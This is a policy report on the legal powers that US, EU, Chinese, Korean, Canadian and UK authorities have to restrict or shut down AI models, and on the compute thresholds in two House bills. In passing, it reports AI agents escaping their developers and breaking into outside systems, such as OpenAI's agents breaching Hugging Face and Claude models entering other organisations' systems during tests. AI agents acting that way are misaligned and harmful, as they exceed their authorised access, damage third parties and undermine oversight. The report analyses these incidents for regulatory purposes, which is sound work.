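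The Commerce Department can use its rules on technology supply chains to cut off Americans' access to a service. The rules are based on an executive order that President Trump issued in 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). They let the department ban any information technology transaction that poses an unacceptable risk and involves technology designed, made or supplied by someone under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction. In 2024, the department used them to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

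Commerce could probably do the same to a Chinese chatbot. It might even be able to act against an American company that runs a model whose weights came from China, since a Chinese company designed the main component. But Anthropic and OpenAI develop their own models, and neither is under a foreign adversary's control, so this power probably doesn't cover them. The Harvard Law Review essay reaches a similar conclusion about Fable 5, because the 2019 order was aimed at technology coming into the country.

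### Production and communications

The Defense Production Act of 1950 has the broadest wording of these statutes. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as necessary to promote the national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act allow the department to direct a company to stop producing something or to divert its facilities to another use. An official could try to order a developer to give the Pentagon the computers running a dangerous model.

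The Defense Production Act is meant to get supplies to the people who need them, so using it to shut down an AI system would be unusual. In 2020, Trump used it to make General Motors build ventilators and to keep meat plants open during the pandemic. The act lets the president allocate resources, but an order that left a developer's computers idle would not allocate them to anybody. If the order gave them to the Pentagon, the developer could restart the model on rented computers, unless the government took those too. The act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

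The Defense Production Act may be more useful for finding out about dangerous models. It lets the government demand information from industry, and President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a war or threat of war. The president may also close radio stations in other national emergencies. A data centre that runs a model may not count as a wire communication facility, because it mostly computes rather than communicates, but the president could presumably close the cables that connect it to the internet. This would cut off outside users, though the company's staff inside the building could still use the model. It might also disconnect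 other businesses in the same data centre.

This power requires a war or threat of war, so it would not be available for most AI accidents. The radio power would be available more often, but closing mobile phone masts to stop people reaching a chatbot would be far too destructive.

### Refusing to buy from a company

The government can also stop using a company's products and tell its contractors to do the same. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and his department ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

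The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the one under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, which refers to any person who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives.

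Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November, the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep enforcing the ban.

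Whatever the full court decides, this power covers only purchases. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Contractors may use it in work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts, although National Law Review expects some to drop it altogether because the boundary is unclear. Everyone else can keep using it. The D.C. Circuit observed that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, so losing the Pentagon as a customer did not cripple the company.

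The case is still relevant to shutdown powers because it shows how far judges may stretch an old statute. National Law Review points out that on the majority's reading, a supplier could be a risk simply because it can push software updates. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to subversive or deceptive conduct. The Pentagon objected that Claude would do too little, which is the opposite of a safety regulator's complaint.

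### Lawsuits by the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can ask a federal judge to stop an American company from doing business with Americans. The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If the commission has reason to believe that a company is breaking this rule, or is about to, it can seek a temporary order within days and a permanent one later.

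The FTC could act much more easily against a developer that lied about its safeguards than against one that was honest about a dangerous model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that somebody would probably find ways round the safeguards, so the Amazon report did not show that Anthropic had deceived anyone. The FTC would have had to call the release unfair, which requires a likely, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. If the likely victims were hospital patients who had never used the model, the FTC would also have had to persuade the judge that they counted as consumers.

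The FTC has obtained strong remedies in AI cases, though on a smaller scale. Everalbum, a photo app, agreed in 2021 to delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Both companies settled, so neither case shows what a judge would impose on a developer that contested the case. The FTC would also have difficulty regulating a model that a company uses only internally, because there may be no consumer transaction.

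### Whether the old powers are enough

The officials who used export controls in June seem satisfied with them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that developers now know about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not cooperate with the government before release. S&P Global (2026) also quotes him as doubting that more regulation "equates to more national security". The June order partly supports his view. Anthropic obeyed within hours, improved its safeguards and promised the government earlier access to future models. Large AI companies want contracts, chips and goodwill from Washington, so in practice they may comply even with a legally doubtful order.

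Neither House bill would clearly have allowed the June order. The Amazon finding was not a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, since the known uses of the technique were tests that hurt nobody and the model had hidden nothing. The FRONTIER Act would have required a danger of mass injury or $1 billion in losses, which would be hard to show, given Anthropic's report that much weaker models could reproduce the same exploit. Anyone who thinks the government was right to act therefore has a reason to prefer the vaguer powers it already has.

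But those powers depend heavily on the company's cooperation, and the developer most willing to keep its system running and risk a court fight may also be the one the government most needs to stop. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running and gone to court, it would have had a good chance of winning on the question of remote access. Judges are often suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021), the Supreme Court ended a national ban on evictions that health officials had issued during the pandemic under a 1944 statute on measures such as fumigation and pest control.

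The existing powers are also poorly suited to a model that escapes its developer's control. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) uses the breach of Hugging Face to argue for a new law. In that case, OpenAI was running an unreleased model for its own purposes. An export order could have kept foreign employees from accessing the model but could not have made American employees turn it off. It might also have removed people needed to fix the problem, a danger Rozenshtein saw in the June order. The FTC could have gone to court, but the agents' attack lasted only about two days.

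Another objection is that officials can use these powers without explaining themselves. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the Amazon technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw that exposed minor vulnerabilities. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the flaw and no end date. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said they did not have to.

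Four House members had asked Lutnick for the missing explanations in a letter on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what would persuade him to lift the order. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, each introduced one of the House bills five weeks later. The FRONTIER Act's procedure would provide answers to all three questions in most cases. The AI Kill Switch Act would do less, but it would give the company a clear route to court.

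Anthropic also wants a statute. On the day of the order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A large developer may hope to influence such a process, but it would also give up a good legal argument that the government has no such power.

On balance, Congress needs to legislate if it wants the government to be able to stop a domestic AI service against its owner's will. The FTC is the only existing agency that can do this directly, and it needs both a breach of consumer law and a judge's approval. Existing powers over foreign customers, foreign models and government purchases are already broad, and the better reason for a new statute in those areas is to control how officials use them. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls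 for a standard way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies when something is wrong. A new law would not achieve this if officials could still choose an export letter because it was quicker, so Congress would also have to restrict the old powers, as the FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause attempts to do.

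## Powers in the European Union and other countries

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order an advanced AI model off the European market under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The power was written specifically for such models, so officials do not have to stretch export rules to stop one. There is no public sign that the Commission has used it. Officials in China and South Korea can also suspend AI services. Canada came close to creating a similar power, and a British bill contains one that could apply to AI indirectly.

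### What the Commission may demand under Article 93

Article 93 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which are companies that put models able to do many different tasks on the EU market. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following "where necessary and appropriate":

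- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for foreign companies, appointing a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if the Commission has evaluated the model and has a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A systemic risk is, roughly, a danger that comes from the abilities of the most powerful models and could affect health, safety or society across the EU.

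Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, Anthropic's revenue rate in May, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. A company would have to defy an order under the AI Kill Switch Act for 70 days to owe the same amount.

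The first item on the list omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a company for neglecting these duties, but it cannot use the first item to require the company to comply. It would have to evaluate the model and use the second item, or go straight to the third.

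The third item has no condition of its own. On a literal reading, the Commission could take a model off the market without evaluating it, although it would need an evaluation before asking for a milder safety fix. EU judges would probably not accept this in an ordinary case, because EU law requires officials to choose the least burdensome measure that works. The Commission would need to explain why a fix was not enough, or why there was no time to try one.

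It is also unclear what withdrawing or recalling a model means, since the Act defines these terms only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. By analogy, withdrawal would stop further supply, and recall would also make existing customers stop using the model. For a model accessed over the internet, both would probably mean blocking access from the EU. It is not clear that either would stop the company from training the model or using it internally. A request to reduce a risk might do so, because Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale.

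### The steps before a request

The Commission would normally begin by asking the provider for information under Article 91. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 experts.

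*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations, allows the European Commission to demand the source code, the model weights and access to the computers that host the model. Evaluators may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging of their activity, so that the company cannot learn the test questions and train the model to pass.

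The Commission may not have enough staff to use all this access. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months. AI companies employ or fund many of the specialists in this small field, so that could rule out many good candidates.

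Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare the matter closed. This procedure, which the AI Act sets out in advance, resembles the one the US Commerce Department had to improvise for the deal that ended the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

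The provider should also get a chance to respond, because the AI Act borrows a rule from EU product safety law that gives companies at least 10 working days to comment on a measure before officials adopt it, unless the matter is too urgent. Fines follow a separate procedure, in which the company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the evidence behind them. The company can challenge a measure or a fine in the EU's General Court immediately, and the judges can suspend a measure while they consider the case. The AI Act has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's 45-day period without ordinary court review.

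### Urgent orders

The Commission also has a faster power under the implementing regulation, rather than the AI Act itself. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and if it finds, at least on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act.

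The Commission can act only if there has been a breach of law, whereas neither US House bill requires one before an emergency order. In theory this requirement seriously limits the Commission, but Article 55 is so broad that officials could usually argue that the danger itself shows the company did not do enough to reduce it.

A company that received an interim order could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the EU's legislators never granted. The AI Act lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but removing a product from the market is much more than a procedural detail. When the legislators wanted to allow interim measures against online platforms, they said so expressly in the Digital Services Act of 2022.

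The Commission's best answer is *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission's power to end breaches of competition law implied a power to take interim measures, even though the regulation did not mention them. The Commission could argue that Article 93 implies the same power, because having a model withdrawn would achieve little if the damage happened first. It is hard to predict whether this argument would succeed.

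The penalty for defying an interim order is also uncertain. Article 101 provides for fines when a company ignores a measure "requested under Article 93", and an interim order under the implementing regulation may not count as one. In an emergency, the Commission might do better to make an urgent request under Article 93 without a hearing.

### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had only requested information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Some requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary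 of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

In October, the AI Office turned to the summer's incidents. One was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had also checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The Commission considered the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded more information. It sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, then told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*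 (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

The Commission may next open formal proceedings, which could end in fines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected it to do so against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not need to open such proceedings before using Article 93.

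Anthropic and OpenAI would both have good arguments. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for testing before release covers the incidents. However, a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. OpenAI could also argue that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone. The Commission would probably reply that the Act's duties had applied since August 2025. The dispute is also political, because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

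*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the Commission to go further and use the "full escalation ladder", up to removal from the market. The letter came from three civil society groups and supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell. However, the Commission's slow pace in the autumn is weak evidence of how it would handle a live emergency, because OpenAI had already stopped its research model when the Commission's powers began, leaving little to withdraw.

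Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*. This extra time matters less as companies replace their older models.

### National authorities and risky AI systems

Each EU country also has market surveillance authorities, regulators that check products on sale. Article 79 lets them act against an AI system that threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, they could use it against a recruitment program that discriminates, regardless of who made the underlying model.

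Under *Article 79* (AI Act Service Desk), a national authority first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act, the authority tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the other EU countries. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, or 30 days for a prohibited practice, the other countries must also act against the system.

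The Article 79 procedure has limited use at the moment. According to an explanatory passage in Springlex, an unofficial online copy of the Act, it applies to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break transparency rules. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. For now, the procedure is most likely to be used against systems that the Act bans outright. Since 2 December, these have included apps that make fake nude images of real people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

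The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, does not amend Articles 79, 93 or 101 of the AI Act. It delays the high-risk rules and transfers responsibility for most systems built by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model from national authorities to the AI Office. These systems include ChatGPT and Claude, so a French or Irish regulator that wants to act against either under the AI Act must now ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act.

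For these systems, the AI Office gains all the powers of a market surveillance authority. EU product safety law lets such an authority order a company to make a product "inoperable", the closest EU equivalent to the shutdown in the AI Kill Switch Act. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company obeys. At Anthropic's May revenue rate, the maximum would be about $6.4 million a day, less than a third of the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum. However, the AI Office has to find a breach of the rules for AI systems, and an agent that escapes from a test may not break any of them.

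### China, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a company breaks them, officials first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which allows officials to close websites and revoke licences for some violations. Where no other law provides a penalty, Article 21 of the Measures lets officials warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

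The Chinese power covers much more than safety. The measures forbid services to generate content that undermines state power or harms national unity, so officials can suspend a chatbot over its political answers. This openly gives officials a power that critics fear an American administration might use under a pretext. But the measures do not cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so officials could not use them to stop an internal model that had become dangerous.

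South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials can investigate if the Minister of Science and ICT suspects a violation. If they confirm one, Article 40 lets the minister order the company to stop or correct it. Because the order is directed at the violation, it would shut a system down only if nothing less would end the violation. The Act also requires companies to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of the largest systems, which would give the minister a basis for acting on safety.

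The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a company with Anthropic's revenue earns in less than 15 seconds. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company would probably comply anyway to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry, but the Korean order relies on voluntary compliance far more than the European one does.

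Section 17 of Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system to stop using it or making it available, if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that its use created "a serious risk of imminent harm". The minister could then have filed the order in the Federal Court, which would have made it enforceable like a judge's order. The government introduced the Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

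This wording avoids one problem in the FRONTIER Act by requiring the harm, not just the risk, to be imminent. Its threshold is also much lower. The bill defined harm to include physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, so one person in serious danger could have been enough. It left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, without which nobody could say which companies the minister could stop.

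The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill could affect AI companies, although it is not about AI. The version the government introduced in November 2025 would let a minister give directions to a regulated organisation when an actual or threatened compromise of computer systems endangered national security. The directions would have to be necessary and proportionate. One of the government's examples was an order to isolate a high-risk system.

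The bill would regulate larger data centres and cloud companies, as well as essential services such as hospitals and water suppliers. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the minister could direct the hospital to disconnect the affected machines. It is less clear that the minister could make a data centre switch off a customer's model that was attacking somebody else. The bill would not cover a developer merely for building AI models, so a developer that ran its models on its own computers abroad might be outside the minister's powers.

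### Trigger, speed and reach across borders

| Power | What must be true first | How fast | Company with no local office |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate"; a risk-reduction request also needs an evaluation and serious concern | At least 10 working days for comments, unless urgent | Covered if it supplies the EU; usually needs a representative there |
| EU, Article 79 | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Up to 15 working days to correct it, then a national ban | Covered; authorities can have websites blocked |
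| China, Article 21 | A breach of the measures | No fixed period; a chance to correct first, unless serious | Authorities can have the service blocked |
| South Korea, Article 40 | A breach found by an investigation | After the investigation | Covered if it affects Korean users; larger companies need a local agent |
| Canada, section 17 (lapsed) | Serious risk of imminent harm | Immediately | Unclear |
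| UK bill, as introduced | A cyber threat to national security | Immediately, if necessary | Mostly covers organisations that serve the UK |

These laws can cover foreign companies that have no office in the country. The AI Act covers any provider that supplies the EU market, and foreign providers must usually appoint a representative so that the Commission has someone to contact. South Korea requires larger foreign companies to appoint a local agent for the same reason.

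Making the company obey is harder. The Commission can collect a fine from property or bank accounts in the EU, but American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. A company with no European assets could ignore a fine if it were willing to give up most of its European business. The authorities would then have to get others to restrict access to its services. Under China's measures, the national internet regulator must have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. EU product safety law lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website or app if nothing else will remove a serious risk. That power covers AI systems, but Article 93 contains no equivalent for models.

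Companies have reacted differently to orders from Italy's data protection authority. In March 2023, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. When the authority issued a similar order against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but its website reportedly kept working for many users.

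South Korea's privacy regulator had more success with DeepSeek. The company suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 on the regulator's recommendation and resumed them in April. People who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension.

Each of these actions stopped or limited a service in one country. While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, OpenAI kept running it elsewhere, and Italians could often still use it through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else. A national restriction may be enough if the danger is to the users themselves, such as a chatbot that gives children harmful advice.

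Even after the Commission withdraws a model from the European market, the model could still attack people there who have never used it. For example, an agent running in Virginia could break into the computer systems of a hospital in Lyon. The Commission could threaten the developer's European sales, and a company that values them might shut the model down everywhere. But only the country where the computers running the model are located can send someone to switch them off, and for most of the leading models that country is the United States.

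## Thresholds set by training compute

The two House bills would cover only the largest AI models, and both measure size by training compute. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. At 2026 prices this is the lower threshold, but the amount of compute it represents changes with the price of computing power.

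### Why laws count computing power

A law that applies during development needs a measure that the developer knows before training ends. Regulating models with dangerous abilities, whatever their size, would be more direct, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release.

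Engineers can estimate training compute before training begins. They multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so its developer would know before training that it would cross the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

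Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave an early defence of counting compute. More of it generally makes a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction tends to bring new abilities, and a more able model can do more harm. Each of these links is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it to the alternatives for deciding which models deserve a closer look, partly for practical reasons:

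- A cloud company can confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the customer's data or methods.
- A developer that cuts compute to avoid the law usually gets a worse model, whereas it might be able to lower a test score without making the model any weaker.
- Large amounts of compute cost a lot, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups.

Compute is much harder for outsiders to measure than for developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that companies increasingly withhold the number of weights and the size of the training data, the two figures used in the estimate above. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, looks for unreported ones partly by checking which models do as well on common tests as the weakest model known to have taken more than 10^25 operations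 to train. This is sensible, but it infers compute from ability, while the laws use compute as a proxy for ability. To measure compute directly, an agency would need records from the developer or its cloud supplier.

### Operations and dollars

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and California's SB 53 also uses it. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold one-tenth as high, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

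The dollar test comes from California's vetoed SB 1047. For its first years, that bill would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act keeps the dollar test but drops the compute test.

Both bills calculate the cost of training at market prices, so a company like Google, which trains models on its own chips, could not avoid coverage by showing that it paid less than a cloud customer would. SB 1047 used the price at the start of training and let the developer reasonably assess it, so a developer could settle once whether its model was covered. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the "prevailing market price" as the Secretary of Homeland Security determines it, but doesn't say on which date. If the Secretary used the current price each year, a model could come under the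 law, or drop out of it, long after its developer had finished it.

As chips get cheaper, smaller and smaller companies can afford to reach a threshold set as a fixed number of operations. A dollar threshold avoids this problem, but the price of computing power has nothing to do with what a model can do.

### How much computing power $100 million buys

Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. A training run might use 40% of that, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, one chip does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million pays for 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations.

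Prices in 2026 were mostly higher than that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals was $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon's cloud division charged $6.88 that month for on-demand rental, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

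| Price of one H100 for an hour | Operations that $100 million buys | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 8.5 × 10^25 | $118 million |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 6.1 × 10^25 | $163 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 5.3 × 10^25 | $190 million |
| $3.53 (median advertised price, October 2026) | 4.1 × 10^25 | $245 million |
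| $6.88 (Amazon, on demand, October 2026) | 2.1 × 10^25 | $478 million |

At each of these prices, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover smaller models than the FRONTIER Act would. The two thresholds would be equal at $1.44 an hour. Below that price, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold would be higher, because the same money would buy more training. At $1 an hour, it would be 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler cite research that found computing power per dollar doubling about every 2.1 years. If the market returned to that trend from $2.74 an hour, the AI Kill Switch Act's dollar threshold would pass the equivalent of 10^26 operations in late 2028.

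The price has risen since late 2025. A model that took 7 × 10^25 operations would have cost $83 million at the October 2025 price and $114 million at the March 2026 price, so it could have come under the Act without any change to the model itself. Prices for newer chips have been even more volatile. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz reported that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks that spring. The B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, so on the same assumptions $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at the start of those six weeks and 6.5 × 10^25 at the end.

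These conversions are rough. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost only about $70 million, assuming an H100 costs $1.80 an hour, which implies that each chip does nearly twice as much useful work as assumed here. A developer can come close to that rate by training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, since the H100 handles them about twice as fast. The FRONTIER Act counts operations the same way at any precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers would make a developer reach the Act's compute threshold after spending less, but would not affect the dollar test.

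The Secretary could apply the dollar test by multiplying the hours on each type of chip by a price, without counting operations. Choosing the price would be the hard part. SemiAnalysis explains that most rental happens on privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, so posted prices may not match what customers pay. Prices also differ by chip. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports price increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, although the two calculate at the same speed and differ mainly in memory.

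A public benchmark for chip rental prices would help. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, announced contracts based on indexes of H100 and B200 rental prices. Its partner, Silicon Data, said that until then two companies buying identical capacity could "pay wildly different prices" without knowing it. CME planned to start on 5 October, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that it would not have regulatory approval by then. The bill could simply require the Secretary to publish one price per chip each year and apply it to training that starts that year, so that developers would know which price applied to them.

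### Which computing power counts

The FRONTIER Act adds up the compute used in the original training run and in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights according to how well the model did. SB 53 counts the same compute, in almost the same words.

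Heim and Koessler recommended that laws count only the original training run instead, because in 2024 the later stages usually added about 1% to its compute, and measuring again after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical. The second reason still partly holds, but the first is out of date. In July 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as "pretraining scale", meaning comparable to the original run, so a law that ignored later stages could now miss half the compute used to train a model.

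**Failed experiments** probably don't count toward the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, since they are neither the original run nor a modification of it. They might count under the AI Kill Switch Act, which refers to the computing power a company used to *develop* a system. Suppose a final run cost $70 million and the trials and abandoned runs before it cost $40 million. In ordinary language, the trials were part of developing the system, and "developed" is broader than "trained", the word SB 1047 used. The company could still argue that only the final run shaped the weights. The broad reading would also be awkward to apply, because a company may use what it learned from a single trial in several models.

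**Distillation** leaves a bigger gap. A developer might use 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then use its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25. Under the FRONTIER Act, the small model would be a new model with its own original run, and would fall well below the threshold. An emergency order against the large model would not automatically cover existing small models distilled from it.

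EU law counts slightly more computing power. Recital 111 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that Heim and Koessler quote, includes the computing power a developer uses to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written. This would cover the computing power used to produce the large model's answers, though apparently not the power used to train that model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could argue that the company developed the small model by using the computing power behind the large one. A court might well find that reading too broad, because nearly every modern model has learned something from the outputs of older ones.

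The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model that a developer had distilled from a covered model if the computing power for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

**Work on somebody else's model** raises the opposite risk, that a threshold will cover too much. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $1,000 fine-tuning it. If the FRONTIER Act adds the original run to the fine-tuning, the start-up has a frontier model. It is also a frontier developer if it "has trained" such a model using that much computing power. A court would probably count only the computing power the start-up used itself, since otherwise thousands of hobbyists would qualify as frontier developers. But that reading would also let companies avoid the threshold by splitting a training run between them. The Commission's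 guidelines of July 2025 offer a compromise, under which someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

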